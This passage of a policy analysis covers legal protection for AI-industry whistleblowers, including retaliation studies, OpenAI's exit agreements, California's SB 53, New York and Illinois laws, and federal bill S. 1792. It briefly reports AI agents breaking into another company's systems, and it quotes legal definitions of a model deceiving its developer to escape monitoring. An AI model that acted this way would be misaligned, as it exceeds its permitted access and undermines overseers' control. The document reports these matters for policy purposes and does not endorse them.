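Whistleblowers suffered retaliation in 57 to 67 percent of Beri and Baker's 30 well-known cases. The range reflects cases in which the record was unclear. Harassment was the most common form, at 27 to 37 percent, followed by unjust dismissal at 20 to 30 percent. Four people received death threats, three of them employees of private companies. Whistleblowing harmed the person's career in 43 to 57 percent of cases and helped it in 17 to 30 percent.

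*How Costly is Whistleblowing?*, by Dey, Heese and Perez Cavazos, found a higher rate of retaliation in a much larger sample of up to 1,168 people who had filed False Claims Act suits. According to the employees' court filings, the company retaliated in 79 percent of cases. It fired the whistleblower in more than a third, harassed them in about 16 percent, threatened them in about 10 percent and demoted them in about 6 percent. Both samples have the biases described earlier, and people who have lost their jobs also have more reason to sue, so neither rate describes whistleblowers in general.

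These people's later careers were more encouraging. Dey and colleagues found career histories for 89 of them on a professional networking site. On average they found new work within about a year, and for 52 percent the next job was at least as good as the old one. About 35 percent changed industry. People whose careers collapsed may be less likely to keep an online profile, so the true outcomes are probably somewhat worse. The researchers also used public records to compare whistleblowers with similar colleagues at the same firms. The whistleblowers' incomes were 7 to 9 percent lower. Ordinary employees bore most of the loss, while middle and senior managers lost little.

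For an AI researcher, changing industry could cost far more than 9 percent. A nurse or accountant who exposes a hospital can do similar work for another employer at similar pay, but an engineer who specializes in very large training runs can use that skill at only a few companies, all of which may hear about her report.

### Does protection bring more reports?

Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2020) found that employees filed more workplace-safety complaints with the regulator after large increases in unemployment benefits, which make losing a job less painful. Violations and penalties also increased, so at least some of the additional complaints were valid. The effect was concentrated in firms where retaliation seemed more likely, such as those with poor employee relations and weak internal controls, as expected if fear of losing their jobs had kept employees quiet.

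This is good evidence that how much workers stand to lose from retaliation affects whether they report. It also suggests that money helps even when workers don't have to sue for it, since they can collect benefits soon after being dismissed. An AI law would need to pay much more to have the same effect, because a few hundred dollars a week would make little difference to someone giving up shares worth millions.

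A legal ban on retaliation seems to work only if breaking it is expensive. Johnson, Schwab and Koval (2022) found that laws against retaliatory firing improved workplace safety, but only where employers faced strong enough penalties for violating them. A few years of one engineer's back pay would do little to deter a developer that expects to gain $500 million from a prohibited run.

Protection can also encourage reports without merit. In a laboratory experiment in *Whistleblower Protection*, by Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider, protection led to more reports of misbehavior, but some were meritless. Reports became less informative to prosecutors, who then had less reason to investigate, and this limited the improvement in deterrence. An earlier version, *Whistle-Blower Protection* (2017), found that the problem was smaller under a stricter, "fact-based" form of protection.

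A laboratory experiment at the University of Hamburg measured another possible drawback, the loss of trust between managers and staff. The experimenters put 147 students in groups of three, with a manager, an employee and a third person from whom the manager could embezzle. The employee stated whether he would report the manager if she embezzled and whether he would if she did not. She could then send him money, which the experimenters tripled, in the hope that he would return some of it, or she could take money from him. Under one form of protection, immunity, she could not take money from an employee who had reported her. Under the other, anonymity, she did not learn whether he had reported her until she had made her decision.

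| Protection | Employees who would report embezzlement | Employees who would report an honest manager | Managers who embezzled | Managers who sent money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72% | 13% | 41% | 30% |
| Immunity | 87% | 31% | 24% | 26% |
| Anonymity | 84% | 22% | 32% | 34% |
| Both | 89% | 54% | 8% | 17% |

With both protections in place, embezzlement almost disappeared, but more than half of the employees were willing to accuse an honest manager, because a report guaranteed that the manager could not take their money. Someone who expects a poor performance review has a similar motive to file a complaint first. Real law partly guards against this by requiring whistleblowers to have a reasonable belief that something is wrong, and by letting the employer defend itself with proof that it would have fired the whistleblower anyway. The experiment had neither safeguard, and the students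 faced no penalty for lying.

The fall in cooperation is harder to interpret. Adding immunity to anonymity cut the share of managers who sent money from 34 to 17 percent. Managers who had embezzled without being reported tended to trust employees more afterward. With both protections, employees reported every embezzlement, so managers never gained trust this way. Part of the lost trust was therefore wrongdoers' trust that employees would stay silent, which a regulator should not regret losing. The false reports are a more serious worry, particularly for an agency with few people who can read a training log.

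### Contracts, equity and arbitration

Companies can discourage reports without punishing anyone. A non-disclosure agreement forbids employees from revealing confidential information, and a non-disparagement agreement forbids them from criticizing the company. Some confidentiality is reasonable, because AI developers have legitimate secrets, such as training methods and the files containing a finished model. But technology companies often word these agreements so broadly that they appear to cover reports to a regulator.

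*Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) points out that such a clause can silence people even if no court would enforce it. Suppose a former engineer would forfeit $2 million in shares by breaking the agreement, and she thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a court would uphold it. Her expected loss from speaking is $200,000, before legal fees. She may well overestimate the risk, because the company wrote the contract and she is not a lawyer.

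Unvested equity also gives a company power over its staff, since an employee dismissed just before shares vest can lose shares worth more than a year's salary. Many employment contracts also require arbitration, in which a private arbitrator decides disputes, usually out of public view. Other employees then never learn that a colleague complained or why. Congress has banned mandatory arbitration of Sarbanes-Oxley claims, but workers who rely on other laws may not be exempt.

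### OpenAI's exit agreements and what followed

OpenAI combined several of these tools in one document. In May 2024 news broke that it was pressing departing employees to sign very broad non-disclosure and non-disparagement terms or lose their vested equity, meaning shares they had already earned. Bullock and Arnold write that the terms would have stopped former employees from criticizing the company indefinitely, even on the basis of public facts. OpenAI quickly apologized and promised not to enforce them.

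A few weeks later, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter calling for a "right to warn" about serious risks from AI. They wanted companies to give up non-disparagement agreements that cover such risks, to create anonymous channels for reporting concerns to the board, regulators and independent experts, and to tolerate public disclosure if those channels failed. Their main legal complaint was that ordinary whistleblower protections "focus on illegal activity", while no law yet covered many of the risks that worried them. A limit on AI development would partly solve this problem by making some dangerous conduct illegal.

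In July 2024 whistleblowers filed a complaint with the SEC alleging that OpenAI's agreements had made staff waive their right to whistleblower rewards and get the company's consent before disclosing information to federal authorities. OpenAI replied that its policy protected employees' right to make protected disclosures and that it had already removed the non-disparagement terms from its exit paperwork. SEC rules forbid anyone, including a private company, from hindering a person from contacting the agency about a possible violation, and they specifically mention confidentiality agreements. This route is useful because the SEC can act against a silencing clause before anyone has lost a job.

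The companies then put some promises in writing. In October 2024 OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns. The same month, Anthropic adopted a version of its Responsible Scaling Policy that let staff report breaches anonymously. In it, Anthropic also promised not to use non-disparagement terms in ways that would discourage people from raising safety concerns publicly. These promises should make it easier to speak up, and an employee could quote them if the company broke them, but a company can rewrite its own policy. Bullock and Arnold similarly note that OpenAI's apology did not change the law that had allowed it to propose the terms, so any other developer could still offer a similar contract. They favor a federal statute that would make waivers of whistleblower rights unenforceable.

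### The disputed dismissals of 2026

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. OpenAI said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". The three deny it and say they dealt with outsiders only as their jobs required.

Wang says she accidentally opened an executive's email, which an IT error had left accessible to her, and reported it within minutes. Balesni says the company told him it no longer trusted him because he was speaking too much to outside safety organizations. Korbak had been a point of contact for one of the independent evaluators investigating a July incident in which OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two days before the dismissals, OpenAI's president signed a White House accord in which developers promised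 to work with external auditors or evaluators.

These details come from Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, an opinion article with Alex Turner and Amber Scorah. The three writers help AI whistleblowers and treat the dismissals as evidence that companies cannot regulate themselves. The public record does not show whether they are right. OpenAI has published no evidence for its accusation, and the account of what managers told the researchers comes from the researchers themselves. Both sides could also be describing the same conversations, if the company thought a researcher needed permission to share something and he thought sharing it was his job.

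Sarbanes-Oxley would probably not help the three even if their account is entirely accurate. An outside evaluator is not a federal agency, a member of Congress or a supervisor, and nothing in their account suggests that they were reporting securities fraud. This is a serious gap for any system that relies on outside evaluators, because evaluators learn much from what staff are willing to explain. Staff who have watched colleagues lose their jobs after such conversations will probably explain less, whatever the real reason for the dismissals.

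### What a lawsuit can restore

Courts are good at replacing lost salary because they can compare the employee's old payslips with what she earns now. They can also order the employer to pay her legal costs and reinstate her. Reinstatement helps her less if her former team no longer trusts her or the project has changed while she was away. AI changes so quickly that an engineer who returns after three years of litigation may find her knowledge out of date.

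Lost shares are harder to compensate. A court can award their value to an employee who was fired, but the two sides may disagree widely about what shares in a private company were worth. Lost future earnings are harder still. If other developers quietly decline to hire her, she has to prove why each one did so, and a company that never employed her may not be liable under the law she is using.

Suppose the $4 million at risk for the engineer in the earlier example consists of $1 million in salary, $1 million in unvested shares and $2 million in lower earnings later in her career. A good verdict might restore the salary and shares, which are half of the total. If her chance of recovering that much is one in five, roughly the share of Sarbanes-Oxley complaints that end well for the employee, she would recover on average only 10 percent of her loss. That would lower the reward she needs in order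 to report from $19 million to $16.6 million. It would fall to $7 million only if she were certain to recover half of her loss.

Some losses have no legal remedy. A whistleblower's former colleagues may stop speaking to her, and at least 47 percent of the whistleblowers Beri and Baker studied worried about social consequences like this. They also cite a study of 26 people involved in pharmaceutical fraud suits, half of whom reported stress-related health problems such as panic attacks and insomnia. Foreign researchers who lose their jobs can also lose the right to stay in the country, and they may have to leave long before a court hears their case.

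## State laws in California, New York and Illinois

Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code protects employees who report a violation of any law, so it covers far more than Sarbanes-Oxley, which protects employees who report securities fraud. According to Counsel Stack's *Cal. Labor Code § 1102.5*, an employee must have reasonable cause to believe that her information discloses a violation of a federal or state statute, or of a federal, state or local rule. She can report it to a government or law enforcement agency, to someone with authority over her, or to a colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem.

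The section does not cover dangers to the public that break no law. CSUDH's *Whistleblower Protection Act*, a notice that a California state university gives its staff, also lists unsafe working conditions, but these concern employees' safety. An engineer who warned that a model could help someone make a biological weapon would have a claim only if she reasonably believed her company was breaking a law. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by a legal research institute, adds that the section leaves out contractors, whom AI companies often hire to test models for dangerous behavior.

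A current lawsuit depends on this older law. Devin Kim, an engineer at Elon Musk's AI company xAI, says the company fired him in September 2025, before he was due to give its leaders a presentation on safety, according to Bloomberg Government's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026). Reuters' *Musk's xAI accused of illegally firing engineer who raised safety concerns* (2026) reports his claim that his efforts to put guardrails on the chatbot Grok made him a target. SB 53 took effect only in January 2026, and the retaliation claims in Sanford Heisler's *Complaint Kim v. xAI and SpaceX* (2026) rest on section 1102.5 and another general section of the Labor Code. Under section 1102.5, Kim must show that he reasonably believed xAI was breaking a law, which is harder than showing that he reasonably believed Grok was unsafe.

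### Which developers and employees SB 53 covers

SB 53 narrows the gap in two ways. It gives AI developers new legal duties, and any employee can report a breach under section 1102.5. It also protects some employees who report a catastrophic risk even if nobody has broken a law.

California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies to frontier developers, defined as anyone who has trained a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations or has started a run meant to exceed that number. Later fine-tuning counts toward the total. Reaching 10^26 operations in 30 days takes nearly 80,000 H100s running at half speed. The threshold is a hundred times the cap in the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues. A covert project that stayed below the SB 53 threshold would fall outside the law unless the same company had already trained a model above it.

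Most of the duties apply only to large frontier developers, those that with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. In January 2026, LawAI could identify only two frontier developers from public information, OpenAI and xAI, and only OpenAI was large. The list has probably grown since. xAI now belongs to SpaceX, whose revenue counts toward the $500 million threshold.

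The protection for reporting catastrophic risks extends only to a "covered employee", meaning one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". The act recognizes four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone gains unauthorized access to a model's parameters, or alters or steals them, and this causes death, injury or loss of property.
- A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
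- A developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to escape controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

Nobody yet knows how many employees this covers. As LawAI notes, anyone who works on information security is in some sense responsible for the risk that a thief will copy the model, so a broad reading could include a large part of a company's staff. A narrow reading might include only the few safety team members who work on catastrophic risks. A court may have to decide, and until then employees would have to guess whether they are covered before reporting.

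### What they may report, and to whom

A covered employee may report a violation of SB 53 or a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

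These conditions exclude some serious dangers. A model's attack on a power grid doesn't count if a person directed it, however many people it harms. A model that was likely to kill hundreds of people in separate incidents might not count either. The definition also excludes lawful federal government activity. LawAI worries that potential whistleblowers will stay silent because they can't tell whether a new and uncertain danger is large enough. An employee doesn't have to be right about the danger, but she needs reasonable cause for her belief, and few people can estimate how many deaths an unprecedented event would cause.

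SB 53's whistleblower chapter refers to foundation models (general-purpose models) of any size, not only those trained with more than 10^26 operations. A covered employee at a frontier developer could therefore report a danger from a much smaller model. This matters because better algorithms keep reducing the computation needed for a given ability.

The employee can report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, someone with authority over her, or another covered employee who can investigate the problem. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* objects that the law does not make clear whether a member of Congress is a federal authority, or whether "the Attorney General" is California's or the country's. The question about Congress remains open, but the Attorney General is probably California's, since the same law requires the Attorney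 General to report each year to the state legislature.

The list does not include journalists or outside evaluators, so this clause would not protect an employee whose company fired him for talking to one, as Mikita Balesni says OpenAI did. It also omits California's Office of Emergency Services (OES), even though OES receives companies' own reports of safety incidents. Section 1102.5 still allows employees to report violations to any government agency, including OES, but it does not cover dangers that break no law.

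Large frontier developers must also run an internal channel through which covered employees can report anonymously. The company must give the employee monthly updates on its investigation and share reports and responses at least quarterly with its officers and directors, except any accused in the report. The channel should make it harder for a manager to suppress a complaint. But it protects anonymity less than it seems to, because the company may know that only a few dozen people could have written a report, and LawAI notes that nothing explicitly forbids the company from finding out who did. An employee needs only good faith to use the channel but reasonable cause to win a retaliation claim, so someone who reports an honest hunch could lose her anonymity and have no claim under SB 53.

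Reports to the state have a similar weakness. The act exempts them from public-records requests, but the Attorney General may pass them to the governor, the legislature, other state agencies and the federal government. Before doing so, the Attorney General must consider public safety, national security, and the developer's trade secrets and cybersecurity. The employee's confidentiality is not on that list, though the act protects it in the Attorney General's annual report.

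### Remedies and penalties

When a covered employee sues a developer, SB 53 divides the burden of proof between them as Sarbanes-Oxley does, in a way that favors the employee. If she wins, the court can order the developer to pay her attorney's fees.

The most useful remedy may be a temporary injunction, a court order that applies while the case continues. The employee needs to show only reasonable cause to believe that the developer broke the whistleblower rules. When weighing whether an order is fair, the judge must consider whether the retaliation would deter other covered employees from reporting. The order stays in force during an appeal. Trevor Murray spent almost 14 years in litigation without recovering his lost pay. An order that kept an engineer in her job from the first months of a case could preserve her salary, and perhaps her vesting shares, before any dispute over their value.

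Lawyers disagree about whether a whistleblower can claim damages under SB 53. Regulatory Oversight's *California Charts the Frontier With First Law Setting Reporting and Compliance Requirements* (2025) describes the relief as limited to injunctions and attorneys' fees, whereas LawAI expects whistleblowers to be entitled to damages. The law's whistleblower section does not mention damages, but it preserves remedies under other California laws, so someone who reports a violation can also sue under section 1102.5. The uncertainty is greater for the people SB 53 was supposed to help, those who report a danger that breaks no law.

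The act also forbids frontier developers from making contracts that prevent covered employees from reporting. This addresses silencing clauses like those in OpenAI's old exit agreements, but it covers only reports to the recipients that the law allows.

The penalties are small. A large frontier developer that fails to publish a required document, makes a false statement, hides an incident or breaks its own safety framework faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation, and only the Attorney General can sue for it. Smaller frontier developers are exempt from these fines, so a start-up with billions of dollars from investors but little revenue could break the rules without paying one. The fines also do not cover retaliation, for which California's Labor Commissioner can impose up to $10,000 per violation. LawAI considers that far too little to deter a company with more than $500 million in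 revenue.

SB 53 pays whistleblowers no reward. Adding the SEC's formula would change little, because 30 percent of a $1 million fine is $300,000, a small fraction of what the engineer in the earlier example would need.

### Three insiders and one undeclared run

A Californian company with more than $500 million in revenue could train a model on 80,000 H100s for a month and tell nobody outside. The secrecy alone would not be illegal, because SB 53 does not limit the size of training runs or require companies to declare them. The company must publish a report when it releases a new model, but not if it keeps the model for its own use. It must still regularly send OES a summary of any assessment it makes of the catastrophic risks from internal use.

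The run could still break SB 53 indirectly. The law requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. If the company committed in its framework to a risk assessment before any run of this size and then skipped it, it broke the law. If it made no such commitment, the run may be lawful however dangerous the model is.

Three people learn of the run: an engineer the company employs at its data center, an evaluator on its safety team, and a self-employed contractor who tests the model for dangerous abilities.

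| | The run breaks the published framework | The run breaks no law but creates a catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Data-center engineer | Protected by section 1102.5 | Probably not protected |
| Safety evaluator | Protected by section 1102.5 and SB 53 | Protected by SB 53 |
| Contractor | Not protected | Not protected |

If the run breaks the framework, the engineer can safely tell any government agency, her manager, or a colleague with authority to investigate. But she would have trouble recognizing the violation, because she knows how many chips ran and for how long, but probably not whether another team assessed the risks. If the run breaks no law, she could tell the evaluator what she knows, and the evaluator could take it to the Attorney General, but the company could then punish the engineer for telling the evaluator.

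The evaluator has the best protection if she reports to someone on the list. If she warns OES or a newspaper about a danger that breaks no law, she loses the protection of SB 53. An evaluator at an outside testing firm would be worse off, because LawAI finds that such firms have no protection from retaliation for reporting or for helping a government investigation. The contractor would be protected only if she persuaded a court that she is really an employee, which LawAI thinks might work for someone who serves one company full-time on a long contract.

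The Labor Code covers only people whose employment contracts fall under California law. A technician at a data center in another state may have no claim, even if the researchers who designed the training run work in San Francisco.

A cap on training would help the engineer even without a new whistleblower clause, though the contractor would still have no protection. If Congress or California banned training runs above a certain size, the engineer would be reporting a violation of a statute, which section 1102.5 already covers. She would need to know only how many chips were used and for how long.

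### How the protected group shrank

Earlier versions of SB 53 covered many more people. An analysis for the California Senate described baseline protection for employees who reported a "critical risk". Another analysis for the California Legislature described the same protection for any employee with reasonable cause for the report. A July 2025 committee analysis for the California Assembly described the bill as protecting both employees and contractors of large developers.

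The final version replaced them with covered employees. According to a September analysis for the California Assembly, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed the bill, while TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed it unless amended. Anthropic supported it, along with labor, civil-society and AI safety groups. The analysis notes that some advocates might not have had time to update their positions, because the latest amendments had appeared in print only at the end of the previous week.

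*California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had sought. *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI* (Ganz and Koch) also finds the protections too weak as written, but argues that the state could make them much better by interpreting them generously.

There is a reasonable case for protecting only the people responsible for safety incidents. LawAI accepts that they are often the best placed to judge a catastrophic risk, so their reports should be better informed. Employees need expertise to judge whether a model could help build a weapon, but not to count chips. Poor reports can also accumulate quickly, as the SEC found when two people sent it 12,000 tips in a year, and California has few officials who could assess a technical claim about a model. Staff who report a broken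 law need less of this expertise, and section 1102.5 protects all of them.

This defense is weaker for a project that managers want to hide. The company decides who is responsible for safety, so it can staff the project only with employees whom SB 53 does not cover. It would be better to base protection on the quality of the report than on the reporter's job. SB 53 already requires reasonable cause, and that requirement alone would exclude an accountant with a vague fear but protect one who had found a damning test result.

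### New York's missing section

New York's frontier AI law, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, does not protect whistleblowers. It originally did, but an amendment removed those provisions, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828* (2026) reports that the governor signed a replacement text on 27 March 2026. The ten sections of that text, published as New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, contain nothing on retaliation, confidential reports by employees or silencing clauses. Members of the public can report safety incidents to a new office in the Department of Financial Services. An employee could presumably do the same, but the act would not protect her job.

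New York's general whistleblower law partly makes up for the omission, because it is stronger than California's. LawAI notes that the New York law covers contractors as well as employees, and protects reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety even if nobody has broken a law. The danger can be to a single person. The RAISE Act leaves rights under other laws intact, so in New York the engineer and the contractor from the example could both have protection for reporting a dangerous but lawful run, which neither has in California. But most leading American developers have their headquarters in California.

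### Illinois's two layers

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's law on 6 July 2026, according to Dunne's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026). Dunne considers the three state laws intentionally coordinated. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* copies much of SB 53's whistleblower section, including the definition of a covered employee, the anonymous channel and the ban on silencing contracts. Unlike California's law, it includes the state's emergency management agency among the recipients of reports. But it leaves out SB 53's rules on the burden of proof, attorney's fees and injunctions, and it creates no private right to sue over violations.

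The more important protection is in the state's general Whistleblower Act, which the new law amends. That act already protected any employee who, in good faith, told a government agency or a supervisor about a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. A new subsection forbids retaliation against an employee who discloses any violation of the AI law in good faith. Unlike the subsections that protect reports of dangers, it doesn't specify who must receive the disclosure. Read literally, it would protect even an employee who went to the press, though a court might read it more narrowly.

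| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 |
| Whistleblower section in the AI law | Yes | No | Yes |
| Who may report a breach of the AI law | Any employee | Employees and contractors, under general law | Any employee |
| Who may report a danger that breaks no law | Covered employees | Employees and contractors, under general law | Any employee, under general law |
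| Maximum main penalty | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Reward | None | None | None |

Illinois and New York also have a rule that is closer to a limit on development than anything in SB 53. A large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state, even in part, unless it has filed a disclosure statement and paid its share of the costs of administering the law. The Illinois agency will publish a list of companies that have filed. A data-center technician could check the list and report a customer that was missing from it, and an official could confirm the tip in minutes.

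The rule would catch a company conducting secret training runs only if it had never filed, because the statement gives the developer's name, addresses, owners and contacts but no information about its runs. The Illinois penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day, or $60,000 over a two-month run. Illinois will also require annual independent audits from 2028, and the auditors will have access to unredacted documents. They may find a broken promise that no employee reported, but they are less likely to find a project that the company kept out of its records.

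### SB 53's first year

As of early December 2026, the public does not know how many reports California has received. From 1 January 2027, the Attorney General must publish an annual summary of the reports from covered employees that the office has reviewed, without names or company secrets. OES must do the same for safety incidents. The Attorney General's summary will not count reports that employees make only inside their companies, or tips to federal authorities that never reach the Attorney General. A low number could mean that developers obey the law, that few employees count as covered, or that insiders are afraid to report.

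No retaliation suit under SB 53's whistleblower section appears to have become public. One year is too short to conclude much from this, since retaliation disputes often start privately and many end in settlement.

Official guidance is also at an early stage. In November 2026 the Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* still treated several basic questions as California's to decide, including which companies the law should cover, how detailed their frameworks should be and how officials should sort information about incidents. By 1 January 2027 the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer. That review does not include the definition of a covered employee, where guidance would help whistleblowers most.

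It is also unclear what officials could do with a good report. LawAI finds that OES has no clear power to make a company change its behavior, that the Attorney General has no clear mandate to act unless someone has broken a law, and that no federal authority has established jurisdiction over catastrophic AI risks. If the safety evaluator reported a dangerous but lawful run while it was under way, SB 53 might protect her job, but it doesn't give anyone the power to stop the run.

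## Federal bills in the US Congress

California's laws would not protect the contractor who learned of the undeclared run, and they might not protect a technician at a data center in another state. A federal law could cover both. The most developed proposal is the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (S. 1792), which Chuck Grassley, a Republican from Iowa, introduced in the US Senate in May 2025 with two other Republicans and three Democrats. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Ted Lieu, a Democrat, sponsored the companion bill in the House, according to Senator Coons's office (2025).

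### What S. 1792 would protect

The bill covers reports of an "AI security vulnerability" or an "AI violation". A security vulnerability is any lapse in security that could let someone, including a foreign entity, acquire "emerging" AI technology, meaning a system at or beyond the state of the art, by theft or other means. An engineer who found that outsiders could copy a leading model's parameters could report this without showing that her company had broken a law or put anyone in danger.

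An AI violation is either a breach of federal law, including regulations, connected with the development, deployment or use of AI, or a "failure to appropriately respond" to a "substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security. The whistleblower's belief that there was a violation has to be reasonable, but it doesn't have to be correct.

The bill covers current and former employees and independent contractors of anyone in commerce who pays them for work, whatever their job title. Under SB 53, protection for reports of catastrophic risk does depend on job title. The employer need not be an AI company, and the bill's definition of a violation does not require the employer to have committed it. If a technician at a cloud company reported that a customer was breaking federal law, the cloud company could not legally fire her for it.

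She could report to a regulatory official, the Attorney General, a regulatory or law enforcement agency, or any member or committee of Congress. She could also tell a supervisor, or a colleague with authority to deal with the problem. An internal report alone is enough, so the bill avoids the gap that defeated Paul Somers's Dodd-Frank claim. The list leaves out journalists and outside evaluators, and it doesn't clearly include international inspectors, such as those in the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues.

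As under Sarbanes-Oxley, a whistleblower who suffers retaliation must first complain to the Labor Department, and can sue in federal court if it has not issued a final decision within 180 days. The burdens of proof are also the same, and she can have a jury trial. If she wins, she gets her old job and seniority back, double her lost pay with interest, and damages that include her legal costs. No contract can waive these rights or force her into arbitration first.

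Under the bill, an employee must file a complaint before suing. The bill borrows the procedure for that complaint from an aviation whistleblower law, which gives employees only 90 days to file. The bill's six-year limit applies to the later lawsuit, so an engineer who spent four months looking for a lawyer might already have lost her claim.

S. 1792 offers no reward, so a whistleblower whose employer does not retaliate against her would receive nothing. It also does not require any agency to investigate what she reports.

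### Where the proposals stood in December 2026

None of the federal proposals appears to have become law by early December 2026. S. 1792 went to the Senate's health and labor committee on the day it was introduced, and *S. 1792* (2026), a page on the bill tracker LegisLetter, showed no further action as of June 2026. Unpassed bills lapse when a new Congress begins in January 2027, so the sponsors of S. 1792 would have to reintroduce it.

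Grassley and Chris Coons, a Democrat from Delaware, have also tried to attach similar protections to the annual defense authorization bill, which Congress treats as essential to pass. The Congressional Record (2026) lists their amendment, number 6115, among more than 200 that senators submitted on 24 June. The Senate ordered it to lie on the table, so senators could bring it up later but had not debated or adopted it. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, thought this route gave the protections their best chance of a vote. They describe the amendment as nearly identical to S. 1792 but stronger because it adds contractors, though the improvement is probably small because S. 1792 already covers independent contractors.

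Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, included whistleblower protections in a much larger House package, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. The 2 June text is a discussion draft without a bill number, and Sayidali and colleagues still called it a draft in August. The draft copies the procedure and remedies of S. 1792 but changes what people may report.

| | S. 1792 | House draft |
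|---|---|---|
| Breach of federal law on AI | Protected | Protected |
| Danger that breaks no law | Protected if someone failed to respond appropriately | Perhaps protected, through a reference to another law |
| Security lapse at a leading developer | Protected | Not listed |
| Refusal to obey an illegal order | Not listed | Perhaps protected, through the same reference |
| Reward | None | None |
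| State laws on AI development | Unaffected | Blocked for three years |

The House draft refers to the law that protects federal employees who report wrongdoing. Because that law was written for civil servants, a court could decide that it does not cover disclosures by an engineer at a private company, who would then be protected only for reporting illegal conduct. If courts do apply it to private employees, the House draft would be broader than S. 1792 in some respects. It would protect an engineer who refused to start a prohibited training run, and it would protect reports of a danger to the public regardless of how the company had responded.

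The House draft would also create more federal duties whose violations insiders could report. Large frontier developers would have to hire licensed auditors and give them unredacted records, or face penalties of up to $1 million for each day of a violation. A company that hid a two-month training run from its auditors could owe $60 million, a thousand times the Illinois penalty for failing to file a disclosure statement over the same period.

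### Would a large but lawful run count as a danger?

The phrase "substantial and specific danger" also comes from the law for federal employees. In *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a clause-by-clause critique of S. 1792, Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) note that courts have interpreted the phrase for three decades. In *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2008), a federal appeals court held that whether a danger qualifies depends on how likely the harm is, how soon it may come and how serious it would be. Gitau and colleagues point out that courts have not required the danger to be catastrophic, whereas SB 53 does. But Bullock and Arnold expect that reports of highly speculative future harms would probably go unprotected.

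By these criteria, the size of a training run is weak evidence of danger. Suppose the undeclared run on 80,000 H100s described earlier is lawful. A technician who has counted the chips doesn't know what the model will be able to do, who will use it or what safeguards the company plans, so a court could easily call her fear speculative. An evaluator who had seen a smaller version of the same model give useful help with a biological weapon would have a much stronger claim.

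Bullock and Arnold describe a company whose internal tests show that its new model can plan and carry out cyberattacks that would cripple infrastructure and cause tens of millions of dollars in damage. Under pressure from competitors, the company adds safeguards that its staff consider easy to get around, and it publicly misrepresents the test results. Bullock and Arnold think it highly uncertain whether any of this is illegal. The damage is far below SB 53's $1 billion threshold, but a court could well find the danger substantial and specific.

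The company in this example would reply that it did respond, by adding safeguards. Gitau and colleagues want Congress to delete the condition about an appropriate response, which they say no comparable federal law contains. They argue that a whistleblower would have to show both that the danger existed and that the response was inadequate, and that even a cosmetic measure would give the company a defense. This somewhat overstates her burden, since a reasonable belief on both points is enough. Read literally, the bill would also fail to protect an engineer who tells her manager about a danger the day she discovers it, because the company has not yet failed to respond. Gitau and colleagues don't mention this problem, though the first warning may be the one most likely to prevent harm.

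### Once a limit makes the run illegal

Under a federal cap on training, the technician would no longer have to judge the danger or the company's response. Breaking the cap would violate federal law, and she would need only a reasonable belief that the company had broken it. The thousand H100s in the earlier example exceeded a cap of 10^24 FLOP by running at half speed for 30 days. If they had actually averaged 35 percent of full speed, the total would be about 9 × 10^23 FLOP and the run would be legal, but the bill would still protect her if her estimate had been reasonable.

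The wording of the cap would affect how early a technician could safely report. S. 1792 protects reports of conduct that a person reasonably believes "constitutes" a violation. At half speed, the thousand chips pass 10^24 operations on the 24th day. If the law forbade only exceeding the cap, a technician who reported on the tenth day would be describing a run that was still legal. Congress could solve this by also making it illegal to start a run that is meant to exceed the cap. The bill would then protect reports made while there was still time to stop the training.

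The limit would also have to be set by federal law or regulation. A voluntary promise such as Anthropic's 14-day waiting period would not count, and neither would a state law. A technician who noticed that a customer was missing from Illinois's list of registered developers would have to rely on Illinois for protection. Gitau and colleagues propose extending the bill to violations of state AI laws, because states have so far legislated faster than Congress.

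### Silencing contracts, unpaid testers and equity

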